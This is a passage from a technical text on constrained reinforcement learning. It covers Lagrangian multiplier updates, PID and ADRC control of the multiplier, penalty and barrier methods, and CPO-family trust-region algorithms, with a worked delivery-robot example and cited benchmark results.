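∇J_r = E[ Σₜ γᵗ A_r(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here A_r is the advantage, the extra future reward an action brings compared with the policy's average action in that state. A step along the gradient makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The agent estimates the gradient from a batch of episodes, using a critic for the advantages, so it needs no dynamics model. Replacing reward with cost in the formula gives the cost gradient, ∇J_c. Most of the experiments below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which takes several such steps on each batch but removes the incentive to move an action's probability too far from its value when the batch was collected.

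The delivery robot learns only one parameter, the probability p of taking the fast route. Its reward is 6 + 4p and its cost is 0.2p, so the gradients are 4 and 0.2. Gradient ascent on the reward alone takes p to 1, and gradient descent on the cost alone takes it to 0. The methods in this section differ in how they combine the two gradients.

### A price that adjusts itself

The classical approach charges a price λ for cost above the limit. The resulting function is the Lagrangian:

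L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ (J_c(π) − d)

Suppose we minimise L over λ ≥ 0 for a fixed policy π. The minimum is J_r(π) if π is feasible, but if π breaks the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound. Maximising this worst case over policies is therefore the same as solving the constrained problem.

Algorithms approach this solution in alternating steps. The policy step treats λ as fixed and applies ordinary reinforcement learning to the reward r − λc. The multiplier step moves λ in the direction that lowers L, and never below zero:

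λ ← max(0, λ + η (J_c − d))

The step size η sets how fast the multiplier changes. Cost-constrained tree search makes the same kind of update during planning, but here the update happens across training batches.

Suppose the delivery robot uses η = 20 and switches to the best policy for the current λ after each update. While it drives fast, λ rises by 20 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 3 per update. While it drives slowly, λ falls by 20 × 0.05 = 1. Starting from zero, λ passes the critical value of 20 after seven updates, and the robot changes to the slow route. λ then cycles around 20, and the robot drives fast in one of every four updates.

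Over a full cycle, the robot averages a reward of 7 and 0.05 collisions per trip, which is the optimum the linear program found. But every policy in the cycle is either unsafe or too cautious, and the robot keeps one of them whenever training stops. A smaller η makes λ swing less but leaves the policies just as extreme.

A policy that changes gradually has a related problem. If p moves at a rate equal to the gradient of L, which is 4 − 0.2λ, and λ follows its own update continuously, then the acceleration of p is −0.04η(p − 0.25). This is the equation of a frictionless pendulum, so p swings around 0.25 forever. In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a standard multiplier method on a problem of almost the same form, with two actions and one constraint, and the policies also kept oscillating.

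### Why the right price exists

For any λ, let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy can reach. D(λ) is never below the best feasible reward, because a feasible policy loses nothing from the term −λ(J_c − d). The minimum of D is therefore an upper bound on the best feasible reward, and the difference between them is the duality gap. For the robot, L is 10 − 0.15λ when driving fast and 6 + 0.05λ when driving slowly. The larger of the two is lowest at λ = 20, where both equal 7, which is also the best feasible reward, so the gap is zero.

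Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that this holds for constrained Markov decision processes in general if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The slow route meets Slater's condition for any limit above zero. No policy can meet it if the designer sets the limit to zero, since the number of collisions can't be negative. A zero limit also causes a practical problem with the multiplier update, because J_c − d is never negative and so λ can never decrease.

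The theorem is not obvious, because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. The proof uses the table x(s, a) from the linear program, which records how often each state-action pair occurs. Any weighted average of two such tables is the table of some policy. So if one policy is best for a strict limit and another for a loose one, some policy has the weighted average of their rewards and, with the same weights, of their costs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, and a standard result in convex analysis then gives a duality gap of zero.

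Neural networks cannot represent every policy, so some gap remains. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can approximate any policy to within a total difference of ε in the action probabilities in each state, the gap is at most a constant times ε / (1 − γ). The constant grows with the size of the rewards and multipliers, and with γ = 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies ε by 100. They tested this on a grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach its goal and avoid the unsafe one with 99 per cent probability. When they made the policy coarser by forcing neighbouring squares to share action probabilities, the gap widened, and with the coarsest policy the agent could not learn the task. They also concede that most networks in use are not flexible enough for the theorem to apply, since they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.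 A normal distribution cannot, for example, give equal weight to passing a pillar on the left and on the right while ruling out a collision.

The result also depends on fixed transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the probabilities lie in a range and the designer plans for the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive unless the range shrinks to a single value.

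Even the right multipliers do not determine how often the robot should drive fast, and assuming that they do is the scalarisation fallacy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues spell out the tempting conclusion that overlooks this, which is that a zero duality gap makes constrained learning no harder than ordinary learning apart from finding the right multipliers.

The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues has the same limitation. It bounds the number of updates before D(λ) comes close to the best feasible reward, but does not bound the policy's cost at that point. When the robot's λ is 19, D(λ) is 7.15, only 2 per cent from the optimum, but the policy drives fast on every trip.

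### From a safe average to a safe final policy

The older guarantees apply to a mixture of all the policies produced during training. After enough updates, an agent that picks one of them at random is nearly optimal and nearly feasible on average. Lu and colleagues object that this requires storing every policy, and that the constraint holds only on average over the random choice. A robot that picked a policy this way each morning could still have a few very bad days. Ding and colleagues add that a good average can hide large swings, and that a proof of eventual convergence is little help if it allows overshooting for any finite time.

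Both groups wanted guarantees for the last policy, and both get them by adding a term that makes the best response to each price unique. The usual choice is an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for spreading probability over several actions. With a bonus of weight τ, the robot's best response to λ is no longer all or nothing:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(4 − 0.2λ) / τ))

As λ increases, p now falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0. With τ = 1 and η = 20, λ settles at about 25.5, where p is 0.25 and the robot exactly meets its limit. The bonus has changed the value at which λ settles but not the policy. In larger problems, it also reduces the reward somewhat, roughly in proportion to τ. Reducing τ brings back the sharp switch between routes, so λ needs smaller steps. With τ = 0.01, the robot cycles again at η = 20.

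Ding and colleagues add a second term that holds λ back, and they update λ and the policy together with the same step size. They proved that the policies converge to the constrained optimum. Their second method uses optimistic gradients, which extrapolate from the previous step to anticipate the next one, and it converges faster by a factor that depends on the problem. If each update also shrinks λ slightly, λ settles where the cost exceeds the limit by μλ, where μ is the strength of the shrinkage. With λ near 20, keeping the robot's excess below 0.001 collisions per trip requires μ below 0.00005. Ding and colleagues point out that if the designer trains with a slightly stricter limit, the last policy need not violate the real limit at all.

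Earlier proofs typically assumed that an episode could start in any state, which is seldom true. Lu and colleagues removed this assumption and calculated how many gradient evaluations their algorithm needs for its last policy to be within a permitted error ε in reward and cost. The algorithm updates the policy one or more times for each change of λ. The table shows how the number of gradient evaluations grows as ε shrinks, leaving out logarithmic factors.

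| Policy updates per change of λ | Gradient evaluations | Extra work to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| As many as it takes to be nearly optimal | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| One | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| One, after a well-trained first policy | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times |
| Two, after a well-trained first policy | 1/ε²·⁷⁵ | 7 times |

Training the first policy well helps because λ changes little between updates, so a policy that starts close to the best response can stay close with a single step each time. A policy that starts far away has to catch up while the best response is still changing.

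These theorems cover policies stored as tables of action probabilities and policies that are linear in given features. Lu and colleagues leave more general function approximation and tests on large control tasks for future work. The permitted error ε also applies to the constraint, so the final policy may exceed the limit by up to ε.

### Controlling the multiplier

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) addresses the oscillations in training deep networks by treating training as a control problem. The cost is the measured quantity, the limit is its set point, and λ is the control input. The classical update is then an integral controller, because λ is η times the running sum of past violations. λ keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit, and the excess penalty then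 makes the policy needlessly cautious. Convergence proofs usually require λ to change more slowly than the policy, which worsens the lag and allows many unsafe updates before the penalty takes full effect.

Their remedy is the PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) found throughout industry. After each batch it computes:

- Δ = J_c − d
- I ← max(0, I + Δ)
- ∂ = max(0, J_c − previous J_c)
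- λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

The integral term, K_I I, is the classical multiplier. It is still necessary, because it keeps growing until no lasting violation remains.

The proportional term, K_P Δ, responds to the current violation and disappears when the cost returns to the limit. In the pendulum equation for the delivery robot, it adds −0.04 K_P times the rate of change of p. This acts as friction, so the oscillations die out and p settles at 0.25. The damping works only if the policy changes gradually. A robot that jumps to the best route for each multiplier value would still drive either fast or slowly on every trip, whatever the controller did.

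The derivative term, K_D ∂, raises the multiplier while the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit. Because ∂ is never negative, this term does not lower the multiplier when the cost falls.

Stooke and colleagues make two further changes to keep learning stable. They divide the combined gradient by 1 + λ, so that a large λ changes the direction of the policy update without greatly increasing its size. They also train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for r − λc would be out of date whenever λ changed quickly.

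They tested the controller with PPO in Safety Gym, on robots ranging from the simple Point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. In one Doggo task they tried a wide range of integral gains without the other terms. Larger gains reduced and finally removed the oscillations, but also lowered reward, because λ jumped between its extremes and the robot was often learning from reward alone or from cost alone. Adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillation at moderate integral gains and kept the reward high. In all four tasks where they totalled the excess cost over training, the proportional term lowered it for integral gains below 0.1. The derivative term removed an initial overshoot.

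The ideal multiplier λ also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the ideal λ by 10, so all the controller's gains must be scaled by the same factor. Stooke and colleagues therefore rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient. In the simplest Point task, learning then proceeded almost identically with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 or 10.

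The evidence since then is mixed. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, compared 12 algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost limit of 25 and five runs of each. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the PID version of PPO earned 2,798 against 1,841 for the classical multiplier. On PointGoal, a navigation task, it earned 6.4 against 21.8. Since the classical rule is a PID controller with two gains set to zero, better gains for PointGoal must exist. The result suggests that gains suited to one group of tasks can work badly in another. (The section "How the methods are compared, and what the comparisons show" covers the Safety Gym rankings and a 2026 sweep over fixed multipliers.)

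### A moving target for the cost

In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this dependence on hand-picked gains. Active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) treats all unmodeled effects as a single disturbance, estimates it from the measurements and cancels it. In training, the disturbance includes noise in the cost estimates and the reward's constant influence on the policy.

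The method also replaces the fixed set point with a moving target, y, which starts at the current cost and approaches the limit smoothly at a speed the designer sets. With a steady starting cost of 65, a limit of 25 and a speed of 0.1 per update, the target is about 41 after 20 updates and 27 after 50. This avoids a sudden jump in λ at the start, but by design it also allows violations early in training.

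Write e for the gap J_c − y. Once the disturbance estimate is substituted in, the multiplier becomes:

λ = (k₁ + ωk₂) e + (k₂ + ω) ė + ωk₁ ∫e − ÿ

The dots are rates of change, k₁ and k₂ are gains, and ω sets how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts. The first three terms are proportional, derivative and integral control. In effect, ADRC is a PID controller that follows a moving target, with gains linked through ω. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on ω that keeps the system stable, and they update it during training.

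The largest reported reductions are 74 per cent in the rate of violations and 67 per cent in average cost, but typical gains are smaller. The table shows the share of training in which the cost exceeded the limit on two simulated tasks. TRPO is an older algorithm related to PPO, and TD3 learns from stored experience.

| Algorithm and task | Classical multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, RacecarGoal | 81% | 72% | 47% |
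| TRPO, CarPush | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TD3, CarPush | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| TD3, RacecarGoal | 75% | 73% | 71% |

Even the best of these agents exceeded the limit for more than a quarter of its training. In a PPO test on RacecarGoal, Zhang and colleagues found that removing the moving target raised the violation rate from 33 to 65 per cent, while removing only the adjustment of ω raised it to 54 per cent. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the moving target, which a PID controller could also follow.

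The stability bound assumes a simplified model in which the cost responds to λ like a weight on a spring, with limits on how sharply the disturbance can vary. The algorithm has to estimate those limits from differences between noisy cost measurements. The bound is a sensible default for ω, but it does not prove that training will be stable.

### Fixed penalties and barriers

Some methods subtract a fixed function of the violation from the reward instead of learning a multiplier. A constant penalty per collision does not work for the delivery robot, but a function whose slope changes at or near the limit can. In the table, x is J_c − d, and each row shows the policy that maximises the robot's reward after the penalty.

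| Method and penalty | Setting | Fast route | Collisions per trip | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O: κ max(0, x) | κ = 10 | 100% | 0.2 | 10 |
| P3O: κ max(0, x) | κ = 40 | 25% | 0.05 | 7 |
| IP3O: κ CELU(x) | κ = 40, α = 0.01 | 21.5% | 0.043 | 6.86 |
| IP3O: κ CELU(x) | κ = 40, α = 1 | 0% | 0 | 6 |
| IPO: −(1/t) log(−x) | t = 10 | 22.5% | 0.045 | 6.9 |
| IPO: −(1/t) log(−x) | t = 100 | 24.75% | 0.0495 | 6.99 |

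P3O, a version of PPO from 2022, penalises only the part of the cost above the limit. Below the limit, the robot gains 4 for each unit of p. Above it, the gain is 4 − 0.2κ, so if κ is greater than 20, the gain is negative and the best policy is exactly at the limit. Mathematicians call such a penalty exact. The general guarantee is that the penalised problem has the right solution as long as κ is larger than the ideal multiplier.

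Nobody knows the ideal multiplier in advance, so the natural precaution is to choose a very large κ. But this makes the slope change abruptly at the best policy. With κ = 1,000, the robot's gradient jumps from 4 to −196 there, and an ordinary step from just above the limit makes the robot far too cautious. Noise in the cost estimate makes this worse. If the penalty is active in a fraction q of batches, the average gradient is 4 − 0.2κq, which is zero at q = 20/κ. The robot therefore settles where half of its cost estimates exceed the limit with κ = 40, but where only 2 per cent do with κ = 1,000. In the second case it drives more slowly than it needs to.

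IP3O, the method introduced in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025), smooths the bend in max(0, x) by replacing it with the CELU function, which equals x above the limit and α(exp(x/α) − 1) below it. A policy that is already safe still gains from reducing its cost, but less and less as the cost falls. This is meant to turn the policy back before it reaches the limit.

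As the table shows, the smoothing makes the robot stop short of the limit when κ is above 20, by a margin of α times the logarithm of κ/20. With α = 1, that margin is larger than the whole limit, so the robot never takes the fast route. Hazra and colleagues state a theorem that IP3O has the same solution as the constrained problem whenever κ is at least the ideal multiplier. In the robot's case, the solutions match only at κ = 20. The paper's second theorem, which bounds the error, allows for a loss that grows with α. A designer therefore needs to choose α to suit the size of the costs.

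Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO, 2019) uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit from below. The robot stops 1/(20t) short of the limit and loses 1/t in reward, so a larger t brings it closer to the optimum. More generally, when the trade-off curve never bends upward, the loss is at most 1/t for each constraint. But with a large t, the penalty stays almost flat until the cost is very near the limit and then rises steeply, which is difficult for a method that moves in finite steps and estimates costs from samples.

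IPO uses a logarithmic barrier, which acts before a breach, although Hazra and colleagues group it with methods that penalise only afterwards. Beyond the limit the barrier is undefined, since a negative number has no real logarithm, so IPO needs a policy that is safe from the start. Stooke and colleagues warn that random initial policies and noisy cost estimates both break this requirement. The comparison by Belouadah and colleagues supports this warning. IPO finished with an average cost above the limit in eight of nine tasks, and in Hopper, a one-legged hopping robot, it also scored only 186, compared with 1,692 for the best method.

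Tingting Ni and Maryam Kamgarpour showed in 2025 that when a barrier method starts from a safe policy, every policy during training stays feasible with high probability, provided each step is small enough relative to the remaining distance from the constraint limit. Their proof relies on conditions on the policy class that do not hold for log-linear policies, one of the simplest kinds, as Lu and colleagues point out.

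Designers can also train a separate network to choose the penalty, as EPO (2024) does. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, EPO was cautious in the five running and swimming tasks, with average costs between 11 and 19 against a limit of 25. In one of these tasks, Ant, its reward was 2,755, while the best method within the limit reached 3,232.

### Switching between reward and cost

CRPO, which Tengyu Xu, Yingbin Liang and Guanghui Lan introduced in 2021, uses the reward and cost gradients in separate steps. After each batch, it estimates the cost. If the estimate is within the limit plus a small tolerance, it updates the policy to increase reward. Otherwise, it updates the policy to reduce cost. The method needs neither a multiplier nor a safe initial policy.

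Suppose the delivery robot changes p by 0.1 per step, with no tolerance. p rises from 0 to 0.3, which is over the limit, then drops to 0.2 and alternates between the two. Half of these alternating policies are unsafe, but the algorithm checks each one, and CRPO returns a policy drawn at random from those that passed. Here that is usually p = 0.2, which is feasible and earns 6.8.

For policies stored as tables, the method's loss of reward and constraint violation provably shrink in proportion to 1/√T after T updates, so halving them takes four times as many updates. As with the older multiplier methods, the guarantee covers a policy drawn at random from the training run, not the final one. It also depends on the constraint check, since some policies that exceed the limit will pass when the estimates are noisy.

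Alternating between opposed gradients can waste many steps, since each one partly undoes the last. Shangding Gu and colleagues proposed a more gradual switch in 2024. Their method follows the reward gradient when the cost is well below the limit, the cost gradient when it is well above, and both in a band around the limit. If the two gradients conflict in that band, the method first removes from each the component that opposes the other. Zhang and colleagues credit this approach with reducing oscillation. But it works only if some direction improves one objective without worsening the other. The delivery robot has only one number to adjust, so its two gradients are exactly opposed and nothing is left after the subtraction. The number would stop changing wherever it entered the band.

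### Correcting according to steepness

All these rules respond to the size of a violation. Belouadah and colleagues argue that they should also respond to how fast the cost changes with the policy. A small step is enough to make the policy safe where the cost falls steeply, and a large one overshoots, but a small step barely reduces the violation where the cost is nearly flat.

Write g for the violation J_c − d. If the cost is close to linear nearby, the shortest step back to the limit is:

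Δθ = −(g / ‖∇g‖²) ∇g

For the robot at p = 1, g is 0.15 and its gradient is 0.2, so the step is −0.75 and takes p exactly to 0.25. Real cost estimates are too noisy for a full correction, so their algorithm, CSPO (constraint-sensitive policy optimisation), aims to remove only a fraction α of the violation. It keeps the classical multiplier and adds the correction to it:

λ_eff = λ + α max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²

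The second term amounts to proportional control that acts only above the limit, with a gain set by the local slope. The designer chooses α between 0 and 1, and the algorithm measures the slope once per batch. (Methods that work out a new multiplier from scratch at each update appear in "Constrained policy optimisation: restricting each update".)

Since the extra term is zero at every feasible policy, CSPO has the same candidate solutions as the original problem. Belouadah and colleagues also prove that a small enough step reduces any violation above a threshold proportional to 1/α. The proof does not cover smaller violations or guarantee safe policies during training.

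In their comparison, CSPO finished within the limit in all nine tasks and, in the four navigation tasks, had the highest reward of any method within the limit. On HalfCheetah, its reward was 2,008, while an algorithm called FOCOPS reached 2,871 and also kept to the limit. Setting α to zero turns CSPO into the classical multiplier method, which finished over the limit in four of the tasks, so the correction seems to help. Recovery was slower where the cost was steep, as the design implies. On a simulated humanoid, CSPO needed about six rounds of training to return to the limit from steep regions and just over two from flat ones.

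The method still needs tuning. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.85 for the running and swimming tasks and 0.3 for navigation, although they propose a rule that sets α from the size of the violation. They name noisy cost gradients as the main weakness, particularly when unsafe events are rare. Random errors make the estimated gradient longer on average than the true one, and CSPO divides by the square of that length. Noise therefore tends to weaken the correction, especially when the agent has seen few unsafe events.

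## Constrained policy optimisation: restricting each update

A learned multiplier rises only after a batch of episodes exceeds the cost limit, so the agent may run several unsafe policies before the multiplier is large enough to correct them. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tries to prevent this. At each update, it considers only policies whose predicted cost is within the limit. It also keeps the new policy close to the current one, because the prediction is unreliable further away.

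### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

An agent can measure the cost of its current policy by running it. Measuring every candidate for the next policy this way would take far too long, since a single batch in the 2017 experiments contained 50,000 or 100,000 steps. Running a dangerous candidate would also cause the harm that the constraint is meant to prevent. The algorithm therefore has to predict a candidate's cost from data the agent collected under the current policy.

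The prediction uses the cost advantage A_c(s, a), the counterpart for cost of the reward advantage in the policy gradient. For a current policy π and a new policy π′, the difference in cost is exactly:

J_c(π′) − J_c(π) = E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with states and actions from π′

The average weights each state by how often π′ visits it, with later visits discounted. The difficulty is that nobody knows which states π′ will visit. CPO uses the states that π visited instead, and takes only the action probabilities from π′:

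predicted J_c(π′) = J_c(π) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ), with states from π and actions from π′

For the delivery robot this prediction is exact, because it always makes its single decision in the same state. But suppose the fast route has a junction where the robot can turn into a crowded alley. The alley has a collision risk of 0.5 and the rest of the route is safe. The robot currently takes the fast route on 10 per cent of trips and turns into the alley on 10 per cent of those, so it averages 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005 collisions per trip.

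A candidate policy raises both probabilities to 50 per cent. Its true cost is 0.125, but its predicted cost is 0.045, which would satisfy a limit of 0.05. The prediction adds 0.02 for taking the fast route more often and 0.02 for choosing the alley more often at the junction. It omits the remaining 0.08, which arises because the robot both reaches the junction more often and chooses the alley more often when it gets there.

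If both probabilities rise only from 10 to 15 per cent, the predicted cost is 0.01 and the true cost is 0.01125. The change is one eighth as large, but the error is one sixty-fourth as large, so restricting the size of each update makes the prediction usable.

Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on the error for any two policies:

J_c(π′) ≤ predicted J_c(π′) + 2γ ε_c TV / (1 − γ)²

TV is the total variation between the policies, averaged over the states that π visits. In each state, it is half the sum of the absolute changes in action probabilities. ε_c is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected cost advantage of the new policy's actions.

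The proof first bounds the total shift in visit frequencies by 2γ/(1 − γ) times TV. This shift occurs because changing the action probabilities diverts some of the agent's path at every time step, and the diverted path may stay different from then on. The proof then uses the fact that each unit of shifted visits can change the average advantage by at most ε_c, and divides by 1 − γ to convert that average into a total cost. TV is an average over visited states, so an algorithm can easily estimate it from samples, unlike the largest change in any state, which earlier bounds of this kind used.

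### The CPO update

One could use the bound to design an algorithm that is safe at every update. The algorithm would add the largest possible error to the predicted cost and require the sum to stay within d. It would use a matching lower bound on reward to ensure that reward never fell. If the first policy were feasible, such an update would always exist, since the agent could keep its current policy.

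But the steps would be very small. Trust-region methods measure the change in a policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. TV is at most √(KL/2), so with γ = 0.99 and ε_c = 0.1 the allowance for error is about 1,400 × √KL. A policy whose cost is 5 below the limit could then change by a KL divergence of at most 0.000013, even if its predicted cost did not rise.

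CPO drops the allowance for error and fixes the maximum KL divergence at a value δ:

- maximise E[ A_r(s, a) ]
- with J_c(π) + E[ A_c(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d
- and average KL divergence from π ≤ δ

All three averages use states from the current policy, and the two advantages use actions from the new policy. In all their experiments, Achiam and colleagues set δ to 0.01, which limits the average total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities to about 0.07.

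The delivery robot with its original two routes shows how the two constraints work together. If it starts by taking the fast route on 10 per cent of trips, the trust region limits its next two policies to about 14.5 and 19.7 per cent. The third update takes it to 25 per cent, where the cost constraint stops it. This is the best policy, and the robot reaches it without exceeding the cost limit, whereas the robot with a learned multiplier cycled around this policy.

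### How much overshoot the guarantee permits

Since CPO omits the allowance for error, a new policy can exceed the limit. The same bound shows by how much:

J_c(π′) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε_c / (1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε_c = 0.1, the permitted overshoot is about 140. If each step costs at most 1, the highest possible discounted cost is 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The guarantee is therefore weaker than the trivial bound given by an agent that is unsafe at every step. The experiments used γ = 0.995, which raises the permitted overshoot to about 563 and the maximum possible cost to 200, while their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

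An ε_c of 0.1, which is not extreme, means that in the worst state the new policy's actions add a tenth of an unsafe step to the expected future cost. The bound is loose because it assumes that every diverted path leads to the worst state and stays there.

To reduce the permitted overshoot from 140 to 1 with the same ε_c, the square root of δ would have to be 140 times smaller. In practice, δ might not need to be quite that small, because ε_c also tends to shrink as the new policy approaches the old one. Even so, the theorem gives designers no practical way to choose δ.

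The bound shows that the overshoot vanishes as the steps shrink. It also shows that the overshoot does not accumulate, because the bound starts from d rather than from the previous policy's cost and so applies afresh to every update that has a feasible solution. However, it assumes exact advantages and an exact solution, neither of which the working algorithm has.

### The working algorithm

To solve the problem for a network with thousands of weights, CPO approximates it. It treats reward and cost as linear in the change of weights, Δθ, and the KL divergence as quadratic:

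- maximise ∇J_r · Δθ
- with J_c − d + ∇J_c · Δθ ≤ 0
- and ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ ≤ δ

H is a matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. It measures how strongly each combination of weight changes affects the action probabilities. The solution has the form:

Δθ = (1/ν) H⁻¹ (∇J_r − λ ∇J_c)

Here λ is again the price of cost, and ν scales the step to fit the trust region. Instead of adjusting the previous λ, CPO calculates it from scratch each time, and for a single constraint there is an explicit formula. If the limit is out of reach in one update, λ is zero and CPO takes the same step as trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), the unconstrained algorithm on which it builds. If the policy is exactly at its limit and more reward would mean more cost, the price is:

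λ = (∇J_rᵀ H⁻¹ ∇J_c) / (∇J_cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇J_c)

For the delivery robot, H cancels and λ is 4/0.2 = 20. This is the critical value, which the learned multiplier took seven updates to exceed. CPO computes it immediately and leaves the robot's policy unchanged.

Inverting H directly would take too much computation. The policy network for the four-legged Ant has about 4,500 weights, so H has about 20 million entries. CPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximates H⁻¹∇J_r and H⁻¹∇J_c by repeatedly multiplying vectors by H.

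The linear and quadratic approximations can be inaccurate over a full step, so CPO carries out a line search. It uses the existing batch to predict the new policy's cost and estimate its KL divergence from the old policy. If either is too high, it shortens the step and checks again. This catches errors in the approximations but not in the predicted cost itself, because the check uses the same states and estimated advantages.

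Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no policy in the trust region has an acceptable predicted cost. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and moves as far as the trust region allows in the direction that reduces cost fastest:

Δθ = −√(2δ / (∇J_cᵀ H⁻¹ ∇J_c)) H⁻¹ ∇J_c

If the delivery robot ever took the fast route on 40 per cent of trips, one recovery step would reduce this to about 33 per cent and a second to 26. The next ordinary update could then bring it to the limit. Recovery takes several updates because the trust region, which prevents large mistakes, also limits the size of each correction.

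Finally, CPO adds a safety margin by constraining a larger cost than the real one. A small neural network learns to predict the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 for the simplest robot and 20 for the others), and the algorithm adds this probability to the cost at each step. Achiam and colleagues call this cost shaping. It also makes the cost rise gradually as the robot approaches danger, whereas the original cost jumps from 0 to 1.

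The algorithm still depends heavily on good cost estimates. It estimates advantages partly from the costs it observes later in the episode and partly from a critic. For the two more complex robots, relying only on observed costs led it to greatly overestimate the cost gradient and take unsafe steps. If the algorithm overestimates how quickly cost falls, it retreats too little. The researchers remedied this by giving the critic more influence, choosing the amount in a search over three settings.

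### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks:

- Circle rewards a robot for running around a circle 20 to 30 units across, and charges a cost of 1 for every step outside a strip 5 or 6 units wide through the middle. There are no walls, so the robot can learn about the edges only through the cost.
- Gather gives a reward of 10 for each apple the robot collects and a cost of 1 for each bomb.

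The robots were a point mass, the Ant and a simple humanoid. The humanoid did only the Circle task, where the cost limit was 5 or 10. In Gather, the limit was 0.1 for the point mass, or roughly one bomb every ten episodes, and 0.2 for the Ant, or roughly one every five.

For comparison, they trained the same robots with a learned multiplier, using the same trust region and line search. The two methods therefore differed mainly in how they set λ. Plain TRPO broke the limits, so the constraints did restrict what the robots could do.

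CPO kept the cost approximately within the limit on all five combinations of robot and task, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. Training with a learned multiplier usually ended with a feasible policy, but the policy was not feasible throughout training. In Ant-Circle, the cost stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose too quickly for the multiplier to adjust. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of zero kept the point mass safe, but could greatly reduce its reward.

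The fixed-penalty test in Ant-Circle used the same setup. A penalty weight of 1 was too weak and a weight of 5 was too strong. CPO did not need a search for the right weight because it calculates the weight from the constraint limit at every update.

Most of the published curves show the shaped cost, which is higher than the real one. In a separate test of the real cost, CPO nearly met the limit without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining overshoot. The bound of several hundred is therefore a poor guide to how the algorithm behaves on these tasks. The curves are averages over five or ten runs, though, so individual runs may have gone over the limit even where the average did not. The multiplier also had a fixed learning rate, which the researchers chose from two values, and improvements such as PID control came later. CPO did much worse on the later Safety Gym benchmark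 (see "How the methods are compared, and what the comparisons show").

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, argue that CPO tends to overshoot the limit and oscillate around it because it relies on noisy estimates of the cost advantage and because the cost constraint has no influence until the policy is close to the limit. CPO therefore does not slow the policy's approach until it is near the limit, and must then use an uncertain estimate to stop it from crossing.

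### Projection and first-order updates

Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO), which Tsung-Yen Yang and colleagues introduced in 2020, handles reward and cost in separate steps. It first takes a TRPO step that ignores cost, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. If the delivery robot takes the fast route on 22 per cent of trips, the reward step might raise that to 28 per cent and the projection lower it to 25.

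Milosevic and colleagues describe PCPO as more stable than CPO but worse at earning reward. One possible reason is that PCPO can take shorter steps. When a policy is exactly at its cost limit and the projection measures distance by KL divergence, PCPO's step points in the same direction as CPO's but is shorter. The projection removes the part of the step that would raise the cost, and PCPO does not extend the remainder to the edge of the trust region. If the reward and cost gradients are 30 degrees apart (in the geometry that H defines), PCPO moves half as far as CPO.

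Both methods need H. First order constrained optimization in policy space (FOCOPS), from Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), avoids it by first ignoring the network and solving for the action probabilities themselves. For a given price λ, the best probabilities near the current policy π have a simple form:

π*(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp( (A_r(s, a) − λ A_c(s, a)) / τ )

The parameter τ sets how far the probabilities may move. If the delivery robot takes the fast route on 20 per cent of trips, setting both λ and τ to 10 raises this to about 23 per cent. With λ at 20, it stays at 20 per cent. FOCOPS then trains the network to match π* using ordinary gradients, which makes it much simpler to program than CPO. FOCOPS has only an approximate bound on the worst-case violation.

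CUP (constrained update projection, 2022) also uses first-order gradients, with one step to improve reward and a projection to correct the cost. Milosevic and colleagues point out that FOCOPS and CUP rely in practice on routines similar to a learned multiplier. In their tests, both methods earned high rewards but far exceeded the cost limit during training.

### A trust region that contains only safe policies

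Milosevic and colleagues' own method, constrained TRPO (C-TRPO), builds the cost limit into the measure of distance between policies. Let m be the current margin, d − J_c(π), and let x be the predicted increase in cost. The trust region becomes:

KL + β [ x − (m − x) log( m / (m − x) ) ] ≤ δ

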